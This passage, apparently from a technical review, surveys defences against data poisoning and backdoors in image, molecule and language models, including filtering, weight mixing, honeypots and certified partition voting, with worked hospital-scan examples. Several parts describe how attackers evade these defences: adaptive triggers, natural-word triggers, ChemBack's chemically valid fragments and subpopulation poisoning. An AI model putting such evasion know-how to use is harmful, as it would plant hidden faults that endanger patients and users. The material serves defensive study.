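| Adap-Blend | 86.4% | 24.1% | 80.2% | 1.9% |

The defence stopped every attack but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 6.1 points. The effect on accuracy varied much more between datasets. In tests with the warping attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.4% to 87.6%, because retraining some of the channels improved the features. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled images, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 64.6%.

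Another pair of STL-10 tests, using only clean images and a backbone with a backdoor, suggests that the loss comes from choosing the data in stages. Filtering and retraining the channels on ordinary data left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.3% against 76.6%, but running the whole method lowered it to 55.2%. All the images that the whole method left out were clean.

The point at which the process stops is also critical. With the blended pattern on CIFAR-10, the results were:

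| Share of data finally used | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Poisoned images included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86.6% | 79.4% | 88 |
| 90% | 87.4% | 5.9% | 13 |
| 85% | 82.3% | 3.7% | 5 |
| 70% | 77.1% | 1.6% | 0 |

Raising the cutoff from 90% to 95% let in 75 more poisoned images and restored the attack. Stopping at 85% lowered accuracy by five points. The images that enter late are difficult, and the model evidently needs many of them. Clean accuracy differed by less than a point between the safe and unsafe settings, so a user who doesn't know how much poison there is can't use it to find the right cutoff.

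This method disadvantages rare cases. Its first stage excludes every small group within a class, so if pneumonia in children looks different from pneumonia in adults and makes up 2% of the scans, none of the children's scans will become seeds. They can enter later, but by then the model has learned mainly from adults, so the children's scans may be difficult for it and be ranked last, alongside the poisoned samples.

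An attacker who knows the backbone, the dataset and the rule for choosing seeds can also defeat the defence. Zhang and colleagues used this knowledge to design a trigger. Their attack succeeded 13.4% of the time when it changed each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, and 92.5% of the time when the limit was 16.

### What a small verified dataset makes possible

A hospital with 4,000 scans of its own can start at the last stage of Trusted Core Bootstrapping, because it doesn't need an algorithm to guess which samples are clean. If it also trusts its backbone, it can leave the channels unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested this version on traffic signs, training only the head and using a clean set a tenth the size of the full dataset. They compared it with two methods that use clean data to repair a model after training.

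| Method, against the blended pattern | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.3% | 90.4% |
| FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the head | 22.2% | 4.5% |
| I-BAU, which reconstructs a trigger and unlearns it | 17.4% | 0.7% |
| Retraining from the clean set outwards | 78.5% | 4.2% |

The two repair methods removed the backdoor by ruining the head. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the head's limited room to change, where the trigger and the genuine task overlap. Retraining lowered performance by less than three points. The hospital should still compare retraining with the simplest option, a head trained only on verified scans. In the invented learning curves, leaving out all 6,000 outside scans raised the error of linear probing by only 0.3 points.

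Verified data can also help clean up a language model. *BeDKD* (2025) uses a small clean set to identify poisoned text, then trains a new model to imitate the compromised one, with "trust" steps on clean data and "punish" steps on the poisoned data. It reports cutting attack success by 98% on three text datasets without significantly reducing accuracy on clean data. *DUP* (2025) needs no separate clean model. It detects suspicious samples, then trains a few parameters to move the model's answers on them away from its earlier ones. Flagging a genuine case by mistake is more serious here than in simple filtering, because the model unlearns the case instead of just not training on it.

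The hospital could also use verified data to measure that kind of damage. It could mix 40 verified scans of a rare condition with the outside scans and run its chosen filter. If the filter removed 12 of the 40, the loss rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. Even this imprecise estimate would show that the filter is unsafe for the condition, a problem that might not show up in overall accuracy.

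### Checking labels against trusted features

The hospital can use a trusted backbone and its own verified scans to check every outside label independently. It trains a head on only those verified scans, runs the outside scans through the model, and flags any whose label differs from the model's prediction.

Suppose this head performs like the clean model in the first invented example, and the clinics' scans consist of 3,600 normal scans, 2,300 ordinary pneumonia scans and the 100 poisoned scans. The head would flag about 88 of the poisoned scans, since it classifies only 12.5% of pneumonia scans with a white square as normal. It would also mistakenly flag about 252 normal scans and 276 ordinary pneumonia scans.

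A radiologist would then have to reread about 615 scans instead of 6,000. About 12 poisoned scans would get through, which may be too few to teach the trigger. Deleting the flagged scans unread would take less work but would discard 12% of the genuine pneumonia cases, the ones that the hospital's own data had not prepared the model to recognise.

The head would also flag a feature collision, but the radiologist would see healthy lungs and return the scan to the training set. A second trusted backbone could help, because feature collisions rarely carry over from one backbone to another. A scan that is classified as abnormal using only one of the two backbones is therefore more suspicious than one classified as abnormal using both.

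A filter that checks whether a sample's content fits its label will miss poisoned samples that fit. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), the trigger is a common word and the attacker's target is related to its meaning. For example, the trigger "tank" is paired with clothes that resemble tank tops. The researchers used a pretrained CLIP model to measure distances for clean and poisoned samples, and the two sets of distances largely overlapped, so no cut-off could separate them.

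### Mixing trusted weights back in

If the user has updated the backbone, the original checkpoint can also help to repair it. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, considered someone who downloads a fine-tuned language model that may have a backdoor, can also download the clean original, and has only a few clean examples. The method combines the two sets of weights,

$$w_{\text{mix}} = m \odot w_{\text{tuned}} + (1-m) \odot w_{\text{original}}$$

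where m is a random list of ones and zeros that decides, weight by weight, which version to keep. The user then fine-tunes the mixture on the clean examples. Resetting many of the weights disrupts the backdoor, and the ones that remain hold enough of the genuine task for it to recover quickly.

The results below are averages over seven attacks on BERT, with 64 clean examples. The last column gives results for the original model fine-tuned on those examples alone.

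| Reviews | Compromised model: accuracy, attack success | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy, attack success | Fine-mixing: accuracy, attack success | Clean examples only: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 films | 91.7%, 100% | 91.4%, 100% | 89.5%, 16.6% | 76.1% |
| IMDB films | 93.3%, 100% | 92.6%, 100% | 91.6%, 17.9% | 69.5% |
| Amazon products | 95.5%, 100% | 94.7%, 100% | 93.6%, 12.0% | 82.6% |

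Fine-mixing lowered accuracy by about two points and kept most of what the model had learned from untrusted data. The averages don't show one failure on IMDB, where a trigger word still worked 66% of the time.

These figures include an extra step for trigger words. It compares each word's internal representation in the two models, then resets the representations of the 200 words that changed most relative to how common they are in ordinary text. A trigger word scored 0.44 on this measure, while other words scored below 0.1. But in a medical model, the name of a rare disease is also uncommon in ordinary text and frequent in the training data, so this step could erase specialist vocabulary. The model's knowledge of conditions missing from the 64 examples might not recover after mixing either, and the experiments on product and film reviews couldn't have revealed this.

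More recent methods build on the idea or compete with it. *Cut the Deadwood Out* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces selected modules of the suspect model with those of one other model and skips the retraining. This suits users who discover a backdoor after deployment and have little clean data. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender plants harmless triggers, such as the word "mn" paired with a string of unrelated words. Its comparisons include Fine-mixing with half of the suspect weights kept.

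None of this applies to linear probing, since a frozen backbone keeps its original weights. The equivalent is to discard the head and train a new one.

### A decoy for easy patterns

Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, protect a language model during fine-tuning without any verified data. They attach a small classifier, called the honeypot, to the first layer of the pretrained model. Early layers mostly record words and phrases, which is enough to recognise a trigger but not to judge whether a review is positive. The honeypot therefore learns the poisoned samples quickly but learns the genuine task badly.

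While the main model trains, the method computes a ratio for each sample,

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{honeypot's loss on } x}{\text{main model's recent average loss}}$$

and ignores the sample if W falls below a threshold, normally 0.1. If the main model's average loss is 0.5, a poisoned review on which the honeypot's loss is 0.02 has a ratio of 0.04 and drops out. A clean review with a honeypot loss of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2 and stays in. After training, the user removes the honeypot.

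Tang and colleagues used RoBERTa and film reviews to compare this with moderate fitting, Zhu and colleagues' method of limiting capacity and training time.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Moderate fitting | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 100% | 16.4% | 6.6% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 52.2% | 7.7% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 60.5% | 20.9% |
| Unusual grammar | 100% | 59.1% | 22.9% |

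Clean accuracy fell by at most two points. For the added word, the remaining attack success rate is about what the model's ordinary mistakes would produce. Attackers who tried to make the poison harder for the honeypot to learn, for example by leaving half of it correctly labelled, raised the sentence trigger's success rate to at most 25%.

With the threshold at 0.05, the word trigger succeeded 34.6% of the time, while clean accuracy was 93.6%, almost the same as at 0.1. Clean accuracy fell to 83.5% at 0.4 and 67.1% at 0.8. Users can therefore tell from clean accuracy when the threshold is too high, but not when it is too low. Planting a known trigger in a copy of verified data would reveal both problems.

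The genuine samples most at risk of being suppressed are those with simple identifying patterns. For example, if a rare implant has an obvious outline and always comes with the same diagnosis, a honeypot could learn it as quickly as a white-square trigger, and the main model would never train on it. These experiments all used text, so it is also uncertain how well the early layers of an image model would separate triggers from signs of disease.

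### Checks specific to a field

In some fields, data must obey rules that don't depend on the model or its features. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the properties of molecules. Each record stores a molecule as both a line of text and a graph of atoms and bonds. The paper's filter, ChemGuard, admits a record only if chemistry software can interpret the text as a valid molecule and that molecule matches the graph.

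Earlier attacks add a trigger to the graph largely without accounting for chemistry. The researchers tried to turn these triggers into valid molecules, but most still failed the check. They then designed ChemBack, which attaches a small, chemically possible fragment where the molecule can accept another bond. The table compares ChemBack with an earlier attack, Motif-Backdoor, when the attacker tries to poison 10% of the data.

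| What the model predicts | Motif-Backdoor: poison admitted | Motif-Backdoor: attack success without filter | Motif-Backdoor: attack success with filter | ChemBack: attack success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into the brain | 11.2% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 69.4% |
| Blocking of an enzyme | 17.4% | 82.7% | 13.4% | 98.9% |
| Side effects | 7.1% | 83.3% | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| Toxicity | 25.2% | 96.4% | 24.6% | 81.8% |

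The filter admitted every ChemBack sample, so it had no effect on that attack. Even for the older attack, part of the improvement comes from the scoring, which counts a triggered molecule as a failed attack if the filter rejects it. Nguyen and colleagues give no attack success rate for an unpoisoned model, so the remaining 46% and 51% are hard to interpret.

ChemBack also evades outlier detection. It uses a fragment that makes the poisoned molecules resemble genuine ones in the attacker's class, as measured by Tanimoto similarity (the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either). After spectral filtering, the attack still succeeded 69% to 99% of the time. Without the similarity step, the success rate after filtering was 29% to 42%. All of these models' layers were trained, which normally helps a detector, so an attacker who knows the field can cancel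 that advantage without seeing the model.

A validity filter takes little compute, and because it doesn't depend on how common a molecule is, it should remove fewer rare cases than a search for outliers. It may still reject some genuine samples, such as metal compounds that break standard rules about how many bonds an atom can form, so a laboratory should check what its filter rejects before deleting it.

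The hospital could run similar checks on its scans, such as whether the scanner named in the file matches the image size and range of pixel values. It might also flag any bright shape in a corner, but this would flag many genuine X-rays too, because they show a metal "L" or "R" there to mark the patient's side. Blanking out the margins of every scan, in training and in use, would remove both the white square and these markers without discarding any patient's scan. An attacker who expected this could place the trigger over the chest, perhaps disguised as an electrode or a piece of tubing, and the scan would then pass these checks.

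## Guaranteed limits on the effect of poisoned data

Filters and other empirical defences rely on assumptions about the poisoned data, and an attacker who knows those assumptions can often evade the defences. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated limit. For example, it might guarantee that the hospital model's answer for a particular scan would stay the same whichever 15 scans an attacker added to the training data.

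### What a certificate promises

Every certificate specifies what the attacker may change and in how many samples (n). Some certificates hold even if the attacker adds arbitrary samples, while others cover only wrong labels or small changes to pixels. No certificate guarantees anything about an attack outside its limits.

The usual measure is certified accuracy. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) defines it as the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly with a guarantee covering at least n poisoned samples. Suppose the hospital's model gets 880 of 1,000 test scans right, and 610 of those answers come with a guarantee against 15 poisoned scans. Its ordinary accuracy is 88% and its certified accuracy at n = 15 is 61%.

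Surviving a known attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate. A model that keeps 85% accuracy under one attack might fall to 30% under a better one. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack within the limits. The true worst-case accuracy may be well above this bound, because the proof may underestimate the model's robustness. An attacker may therefore be unable to change some answers that lack a certificate.

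### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the most widely used certificate. The user divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models vote on every new input. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a shard based only on that sample's contents, so adding a poisoned sample can't move any other sample to a different shard.

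Each added or removed sample can therefore affect only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. The answer is safe against n added or removed samples if

$$\text{lead} \geq 2n + 1$$

Suppose the hospital divides its 10,000 scans into 50 shards of about 200. For one patient, 41 models vote for "pneumonia" and 9 for "normal". Up to 15 poisoned scans cannot change the answer, since 15 switched votes would still leave a majority of 26 to 24. Altering an existing scan can switch two votes, because the altered version may land in a different shard, so the guarantee covers only seven altered scans.

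The hospital doesn't need a clean copy of its data to use this guarantee. If attackers have already added 15 or fewer scans, the vote still gives the answer it would have given without those scans.

The guarantee also covers triggers, because the models vote on a scan with a white square as they would on any other input. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, add the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. Voting would not prevent mistakes that even a clean model makes on triggered scans.

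Fifty shards would give no guarantee against the 100 poisoned scans in that example, because the poison could reach every shard. With 250 shards of 40 scans, an answer would be safe if at least 226 models agreed on it. But models trained on 40 scans may be too inaccurate to agree that often.

Levine and Feizi's results show how much this depends on the task. The table gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images could tolerate.

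| Dataset | Images added or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9 | Over 300 |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

For the last column, Levine and Feizi assumed that the attacker could change only labels. Every model could then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels had to be divided into shards. The improvement comes partly from the weaker attacker and partly from the models having much better features.

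*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that the original method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 46% against 10 poisoned images and 34% against 20. Their version trains more models on overlapping sets of data, which raised certified accuracy by at most three to five points, depending on the dataset, without lowering clean accuracy.

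### Why the backbone must be trusted

Wang and Feizi estimate the largest practical number of shards by dividing the dataset size by the number of samples one model needs. A good pretrained backbone reduces the number of samples needed. In the invented learning curves, training on 200 scans gives an error of 20% with linear probing and 56% with full fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

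Voting also takes little computation with a frozen backbone, because the hospital can compute each scan's features once and pass them to every head. Even 250 linear heads would have only 384,500 parameters, far fewer than the tens of millions in a typical backbone. Separate networks take more computation to run. When Wang and Feizi replaced one large network with 16 smaller ones, training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9, but classifying the test images took nearly six times as long.

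The guarantee fails if the shared backbone was trained on untrusted data. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its backbone on all 10,000 scans, freezes it, and then trains 50 heads on separate shards. A single poisoned scan could then change the features that all 50 heads use, and so change all 50 votes.

An inherited trigger causes a similar problem. Every head receives the same altered features, so all 50 may vote for the attacker's answer. A unanimous vote gives the strongest possible guarantee that a few poisoned scans in the hospital's own data didn't decide the answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

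However, partition voting doesn't require a frozen backbone. Each model can update its own copy, as long as the copy starts from the trusted original and the only untrusted data it trains on comes from that model's shard.

### Dividing the data by source

Data doesn't have to be split into shards at random. Wang and Feizi describe a related method that groups data by collection time, which protects against attacks that start late enough or are short enough. The hospital could instead group the outside scans by clinic.

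It would train eight models, each on all 4,000 of its verified scans and the scans from a different clinic. The verified scans can go into every training set because the attacker can't change them. A dishonest clinic then controls one vote, however many scans it poisons. If at least six of the eight models agree, one dishonest clinic can't change the answer, and if at least seven agree, two can't.

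This guarantee requires giving up most of the benefit of pooling the data. If each clinic sent 750 scans, a single model would have the following errors, based on the invented learning curves.

| Training scans | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's own 4,000 | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Own scans and one clinic's | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| All 10,000 | 10.2% | 7.0% |

Voting might recover some of the difference, since the eight models were trained on scans from different clinics. The hospital must also know where each scan came from, and the clinics must be independent. If several clinics used the same labelling company, one dishonest employee there could control several votes.

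### A guarantee for a handful of samples

FCert is designed for users with only a few labelled samples per class. It uses a trusted frozen backbone and doesn't train a head. For each new input, it measures the distance between the input's features and those of every labelled sample. Within each class, it discards an equal number of the smallest and largest distances and averages the rest. It then predicts the class with the lowest average.

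Suppose a new scan lies at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from five pneumonia scans, and at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 from five normal ones. If FCert discards the two smallest and two largest distances in each class, it compares 3 with 8 and classifies the scan as pneumonia. An attacker who can replace two scans in each class does the most damage by replacing the two nearest pneumonia scans with distant ones and the two farthest normal scans with close ones. FCert then compares 5 with 6 and still classifies the scan as pneumonia. If the attacker could poison three of the five scans in a class, they would control the middle distance and the guarantee would no longer hold.

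Wang and colleagues tested FCert with CLIP and DINOv2 on three image collections. Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as linear probing. Its certified accuracy, which holds against any attack within the limit, was higher than linear probing's accuracy under one feature-collision attack.

Protection ends abruptly when too many images are poisoned. In a test with 15 bird species and 15 images of each, FCert discarded the five smallest and five largest distances. Its accuracy was 98.0% with no poisoned images, but an actual attack reduced it to 94.0% with four poisoned images per species, 53.6% with six and zero with eight.

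Wang and colleagues assume that the backbone is trustworthy and leave triggers in test images to future work. Their method also needs features that keep the classes far apart. It may work less well on chest X-rays than on bird images, because a simple distance gives no special weight to signs of disease. If the backbone's features depend strongly on the type of scanner, scans from the same machine could be closer together than scans with the same diagnosis.

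### Limiting the size of each change

Another kind of certificate assumes a limit on how far the attacker can alter the training images, rather than on how many they can alter. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add random noise to all the training images, remove it with an image-generating model, and train a classifier on the result. They repeat this many times and take a majority vote of the classifiers. If the vote is stable under large random changes, a much smaller deliberate change can't overturn it, except with a small probability that the user sets.

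The guarantee required 10,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as the noise increased. The guarantee holds only if the total change across all the images is small. It doesn't cover wrong labels, so it would not apply to the dishonest clinic's relabelled pneumonia scans.

Practical protection was much easier to achieve than a guarantee. With a little noise, the same cleaning step cut the success of Bullseye Polytope, the strongest of the earlier clean-label attacks, from 100% to at most 4% on a pretrained model whose backbone the attacker knew. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Hong and colleagues found that as few as one training run could give this protection, but a single run provides no guarantee.

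### Tracking every parameter an attacker could reach

Certificates based on voting require the user to train many models. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead analyses one ordinary training run. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, maintains an interval for each parameter that contains every value an attacker could make that parameter take.

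1. At the start, the lower and upper ends of each interval both equal the parameter's initial value.
2. For each batch, the method finds the range of gradients that every sample could produce with any parameters inside the current intervals. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that a sample makes to a parameter.
3. It assumes that the attacker controls up to n samples in the batch and calculates the lowest and highest possible average gradients, g_L and g_U.
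4. It moves the ends of the interval to cover both extremes, where η is the learning rate:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \eta\, g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \eta\, g_L$$

5. After training, it calculates the range of scores that each class could receive with any parameters inside the final intervals. An answer is certain if the lowest possible score for its class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

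For example, take one parameter that starts at 0, a batch of 100 samples and a learning rate of 0.1. If every clean sample has a gradient of −0.5, one step of normal training moves the parameter to 0.05. Suppose an attacker can replace five samples, and the training procedure limits each gradient to between −1 and 1. The average gradient then lies between −0.525 and −0.425, so the parameter ends up between 0.0425 and 0.0525. In the next step, even the clean samples' gradients are uncertain, because they depend on the parameter's value. The interval therefore tends to widen as training continues.

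This calculation usually takes less than twice as long as normal training, but its bounds can be very loose. The method assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, even though the five samples that do the most damage to one parameter are unlikely to do the most damage to all the others. The bounds weaken roughly exponentially as networks get deeper, and are also weaker for tasks with many classes. Useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal.

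The limit n also applies to each batch, not the whole dataset. If the hospital trained in batches of 32, all 32 scans in a batch could be among the 100 poisoned ones, and the guarantee would be useless. If it used all 10,000 scans in every step, the 100 poisoned scans would be only 1% of the batch.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaces the intervals with an exact optimisation problem that accounts for how the parameters depend on one another. This gives tighter bounds, but the problem grows with the size of the network, the size of the batch and the number of training steps, and can take too much computation to solve.

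### Retinal scans and steering angles

Sosnin and colleagues tested the interval method on a case much like the hospital's, classifying retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They pretrained a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer of 100 units on scans without drusen (deposits under the retina). They then froze the convolutional layers and fine-tuned the dense layer with the drusen scans included. Each batch had 6,000 scans, of which 3,000 showed drusen and could be poisoned.

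Fine-tuning improved accuracy, but the guaranteed accuracy fell as the assumed number of poisoned scans rose. With about 600 mislabelled scans per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, the guaranteed accuracy was no higher than the accuracy of the original pretrained model. Beyond that point, the method could no longer prove that training on the suspect scans was better than leaving them out. Because the bounds are loose, an attacker might need to mislabel many more than 600 scans per batch to cancel the improvement.

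If the attacker could instead change pixels by up to 0.02, without changing labels, the guaranteed gain disappeared at about 500 scans per batch.

These figures are for accuracy on ordinary scans. Sosnin and colleagues' separate guarantee against triggers was much weaker. Even with no poisoned training data, allowing changes of 0.009 per pixel at test time lowered the guaranteed accuracy to below 50%. The network was too sensitive to small changes in its input for the method to rule out a trigger.

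Their other fine-tuning test used PilotNet, a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They pretrained it on five driving videos and fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, assuming that an attacker could slightly change some of the recorded angles. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video. But the guaranteed limit on the error got worse as the number of changed angles increased, at a rate that depended strongly on how far the attacker could change each one.

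Sosnin and colleagues compared their interval method with partition voting on handwritten digits with changed labels. Partition voting did at least as well in every setting, but it used 3,000 models, while the interval method analysed one. The interval method is therefore most useful for examining an existing training procedure, or when there is too little data to divide into shards.

### Certificates for LoRA and larger models

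In July 2025, *Tuning without Peeking* described robust guarantees for large language models as elusive. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have since applied partition voting to LoRA. They split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 shards of 100. For OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, they trained a separate rank-eight LoRA correction on each shard. The certificate covers attacks that try to make the models choose a different valid tool call.

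| Training | Correct tool chosen | Poisoned examples an attacker would need (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – |
| LoRA on the last 3 layers | 54% | 163 |
| LoRA on all layers | 67% | 249 |

With 500 shards, the figures in the last column can't exceed about 250, so LoRA on all layers came very close to the maximum. Updating more of the model improved both accuracy and the guarantee, probably because more accurate models agree more often. So freezing more layers doesn't necessarily make partition voting more secure. The guarantee also applies to wrong answers, and even the best version chose the wrong tool a third of the time.

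The main drawback is that answering took 150 seconds on a single processor instead of 0.3. Updating only the last three layers made it about six times faster, and running the models in parallel could remove the delay.

Ghitu and Wicker also trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on human preferences between pairs of answers. They used only 20 shards, so no guarantee based on a single vote could cover more than nine poisoned examples. For Gemma2-2B, ordinary voting could guarantee on only 9.6% of prompts that nine poisoned examples would not change the first token of the answer (a word or part of a word). A two-stage vote raised this to 42.4%.

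Voting also helped when far more data was poisoned than its guarantee covers. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach every shard, the attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, while the same attack succeeded 5.7% of the time against the 20 voting models.

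## Weighing lost accuracy against the risk of a trigger

Most hospitals will train a model without a certificate, because the guarantees cover too little poisoned data or reduce accuracy too much. They must then choose between a method that makes fewer ordinary mistakes and one that may be harder to attack. They can compare the two by estimating how much harm each would cause per scan.

### Expected loss per scan

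The rule below is original arithmetic, not a published standard, and all the numbers in the example are invented. For each training method,

$$\text{expected loss per input} = e\,C_o + q\,(p\,s + h\,r)\,C_t$$

Here e is the ordinary error rate, C_o is the average cost of an ordinary error and C_t is the average cost of a triggered one. The chance that the outside data contain a trigger for the model to learn is p, and the success rate of such a trigger is s. The chance that the backbone already has a trigger is h, and its success rate is r. Both s and r depend on the training method. The share of inputs that would carry the trigger if a backdoor existed is q.

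| | Frozen backbone | Updated backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error (e) | 10% | 7% |
| Learned trigger (p × s) | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0300 | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| Inherited trigger (h × r) | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0030 |
| Chance that a triggered scan gets the attacker's answer | 0.0395 | 0.0505 |

Freezing lowers the chance of a triggered error by 0.011 but adds three percentage points of ordinary error. It has the lower expected loss only if

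$$\frac{C_t}{C_o} > \frac{0.03}{0.011\,q}$$

If one scan in 1,000 carried the trigger, freezing the model would cause 3,000 extra ordinary errors over 100,000 scans and prevent an average of 1.1 triggered ones. To justify freezing, a triggered error would have to be about 2,700 times as harmful as an ordinary one. The required ratio falls to about 270 if 1% of scans carry the trigger, and to 27 if 10% do.

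The medical harm to each patient is unlikely to produce such a ratio. In the hospital's case, every triggered error is a missed pneumonia, while ordinary errors include false alarms. The clean model in the first invented example made 42 false alarms and missed 48 cases of pneumonia. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, a triggered error is only about 1.7 times as harmful as the average ordinary error. To reach 2,700, the hospital would have to count the wider harm from sabotage, such as withdrawing the software from every ward. On expected loss alone, the hospital should update the backbone.

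### When the answer reverses

Freezing improves security only if the protection it gives against learned triggers outweighs the inherited triggers it preserves:

$$p\,(s_{\text{updated}} - s_{\text{frozen}}) > h\,(r_{\text{frozen}} - r_{\text{updated}})$$

In the example, the left side is 0.0175 and the right side is 0.0065. Modest changes to the inputs can reverse the inequality. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps q at 0.001.

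| Change to the example | Security gain from freezing | Cost ratio above which freezing pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0110 | 2,700 |
| Learned triggers succeed 95% of the time under both methods | −0.0065 | Never |
| The chance of an inherited trigger is 3% | −0.0020 | Never |
| An inherited trigger is dormant when frozen and succeeds 87% of the time after updating | 0.0262 | 1,100 |
| Updating improves accuracy by only half a point | 0.0110 | 450 |

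"Never" means that updating is both more accurate and more secure, so no cost ratio can favour freezing.

The weakest assumption is the 35-point difference between the two values of s. If the other inputs stay the same, freezing is safer only if it keeps a learned trigger's success rate below 82%. Zhang and colleagues' patch succeeded 92% of the time against a frozen backbone, although their head was more flexible than a linear one. A hospital can't assume that freezing gives it any net protection until it has measured s on its own system.

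The hospital can tell which method is more secure without knowing p and h precisely. With these success rates, freezing is safer if a learned trigger is at least 1.9 times as likely as an inherited one. A hospital could reasonably believe that if its backbone is carefully documented and it barely knows the eight clinics, but not if it downloaded the backbone from an anonymous account.

Freezing can also give better accuracy, as it did when Enda and colleagues tested UNI on tumours from another region. If the frozen model is at least as accurate as the updated one where the hospital will use it, and is also more secure, the hospital doesn't need to weigh accuracy against security.

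### An attacker who chooses the patient

An attacker chooses q, the share of scans that carry the trigger, but expected loss treats it as the frequency of a natural event. The attacker might use the trigger on a single patient, or wait and put it on every scan on a single day. If one scan in 100,000 carries the trigger, freezing lowers expected loss only if a triggered error does more than 270,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The rule would therefore give almost no weight to a planned attack on one person.

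If the hospital starts checking its outside scans more carefully, an attacker may target the backbone instead, so p and h depend on the hospital's own decisions, as well as on what an attack costs and who would gain from it. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheme in which 200 to 500 people pose as patients and give scripted medical histories. They estimate that recruiting these people would cost $20,000 to $200,000, though they have low confidence in the scenario. A technician who already handles the scans would spend almost nothing.

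The harm would also be more uneven than the average of 1.1 fewer triggered errors suggests. Most likely there would be no backdoor and no triggered errors, but if the clinics' scans were poisoned, 100 triggered scans would produce about 60 errors with a frozen backbone and 95 with an updated one.

The hospital can use a worst-case rule alongside expected loss. It decides in advance how much harm it could tolerate from one successful attack, rejects every method that could exceed this limit, and chooses the method with the lowest expected loss from the rest. For this calculation it assumes that the attacker has already planted a trigger, so p and h no longer matter.

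| What the hospital can rule out | Worst success rate, frozen | Worst success rate, updated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| An inherited trigger | 60% | 95% |
| A learned trigger | 95% | 30% |

If the hospital can't rule out either kind of trigger, freezing and updating are equally bad in the worst case. The hospital would then have to limit the harm another way, for example by restricting what the software may decide without a person.

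Suppose the hospital sees 40 patients with pneumonia a day and lets the software clear "normal" scans without review. An attacker who could put the trigger on every scan would cause 38 missed cases a day, or 1,140 in a month. A radiologist who reread a random tenth of the cleared scans each day would find about four missed cases, instead of the usual one every two days. If staff stopped using the software after three such days, the total would be 114 missed cases.

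Random checks don't help much against an attack on one patient, because nine times out of ten the radiologist wouldn't reread that patient's scan. They also take longer to expose an attacker who uses the trigger rarely. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a backdoored medical system that had passed standard validation would probably run undetected for 6 to 24 months. The estimate is their expert judgement, since they know of no such incident to measure.

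### Patients hidden by the average

Some attacks harm a whole group of patients without putting a mark on their scans. NIST describes subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker poisons training samples from people with certain features, causing errors that extend to everyone who shares those features. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned samples proportional to the size of the group. NIST also cites an impossibility result for defending against these attacks.

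The patients' own characteristics act as the trigger, so q is the group's share of all scans. If a group accounts for 2% of scans and the success rates are the same as before, freezing is the better choice once a triggered error does about 140 times as much harm as an ordinary one, instead of 2,700 times.

Such an attack would barely change overall accuracy. If the error rate for that 2% rose from 10% to 60%, the hospital's overall error rate would rise by only one percentage point. Staff who did notice might not suspect sabotage. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a poisoned model misses pneumonia in certain demographic groups, and investigators may at first attribute the pattern to known inequalities in health care. Abtahi and colleagues suggest having radiologists review cases where the current model disagrees with its earlier versions, but nobody has validated this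 method in clinics.

Ordinary fine-tuning can harm a group in the same way. Suppose updating lowers overall error from 10% to 7% but raises it from 10% to 25% for children, who make up 5% of patients. Under the expected-loss rule, the hospital would accept the update because everyone else's error falls to about 6%. The hospital should therefore calculate the loss separately for each important group and set a limit on how much worse any group may become.

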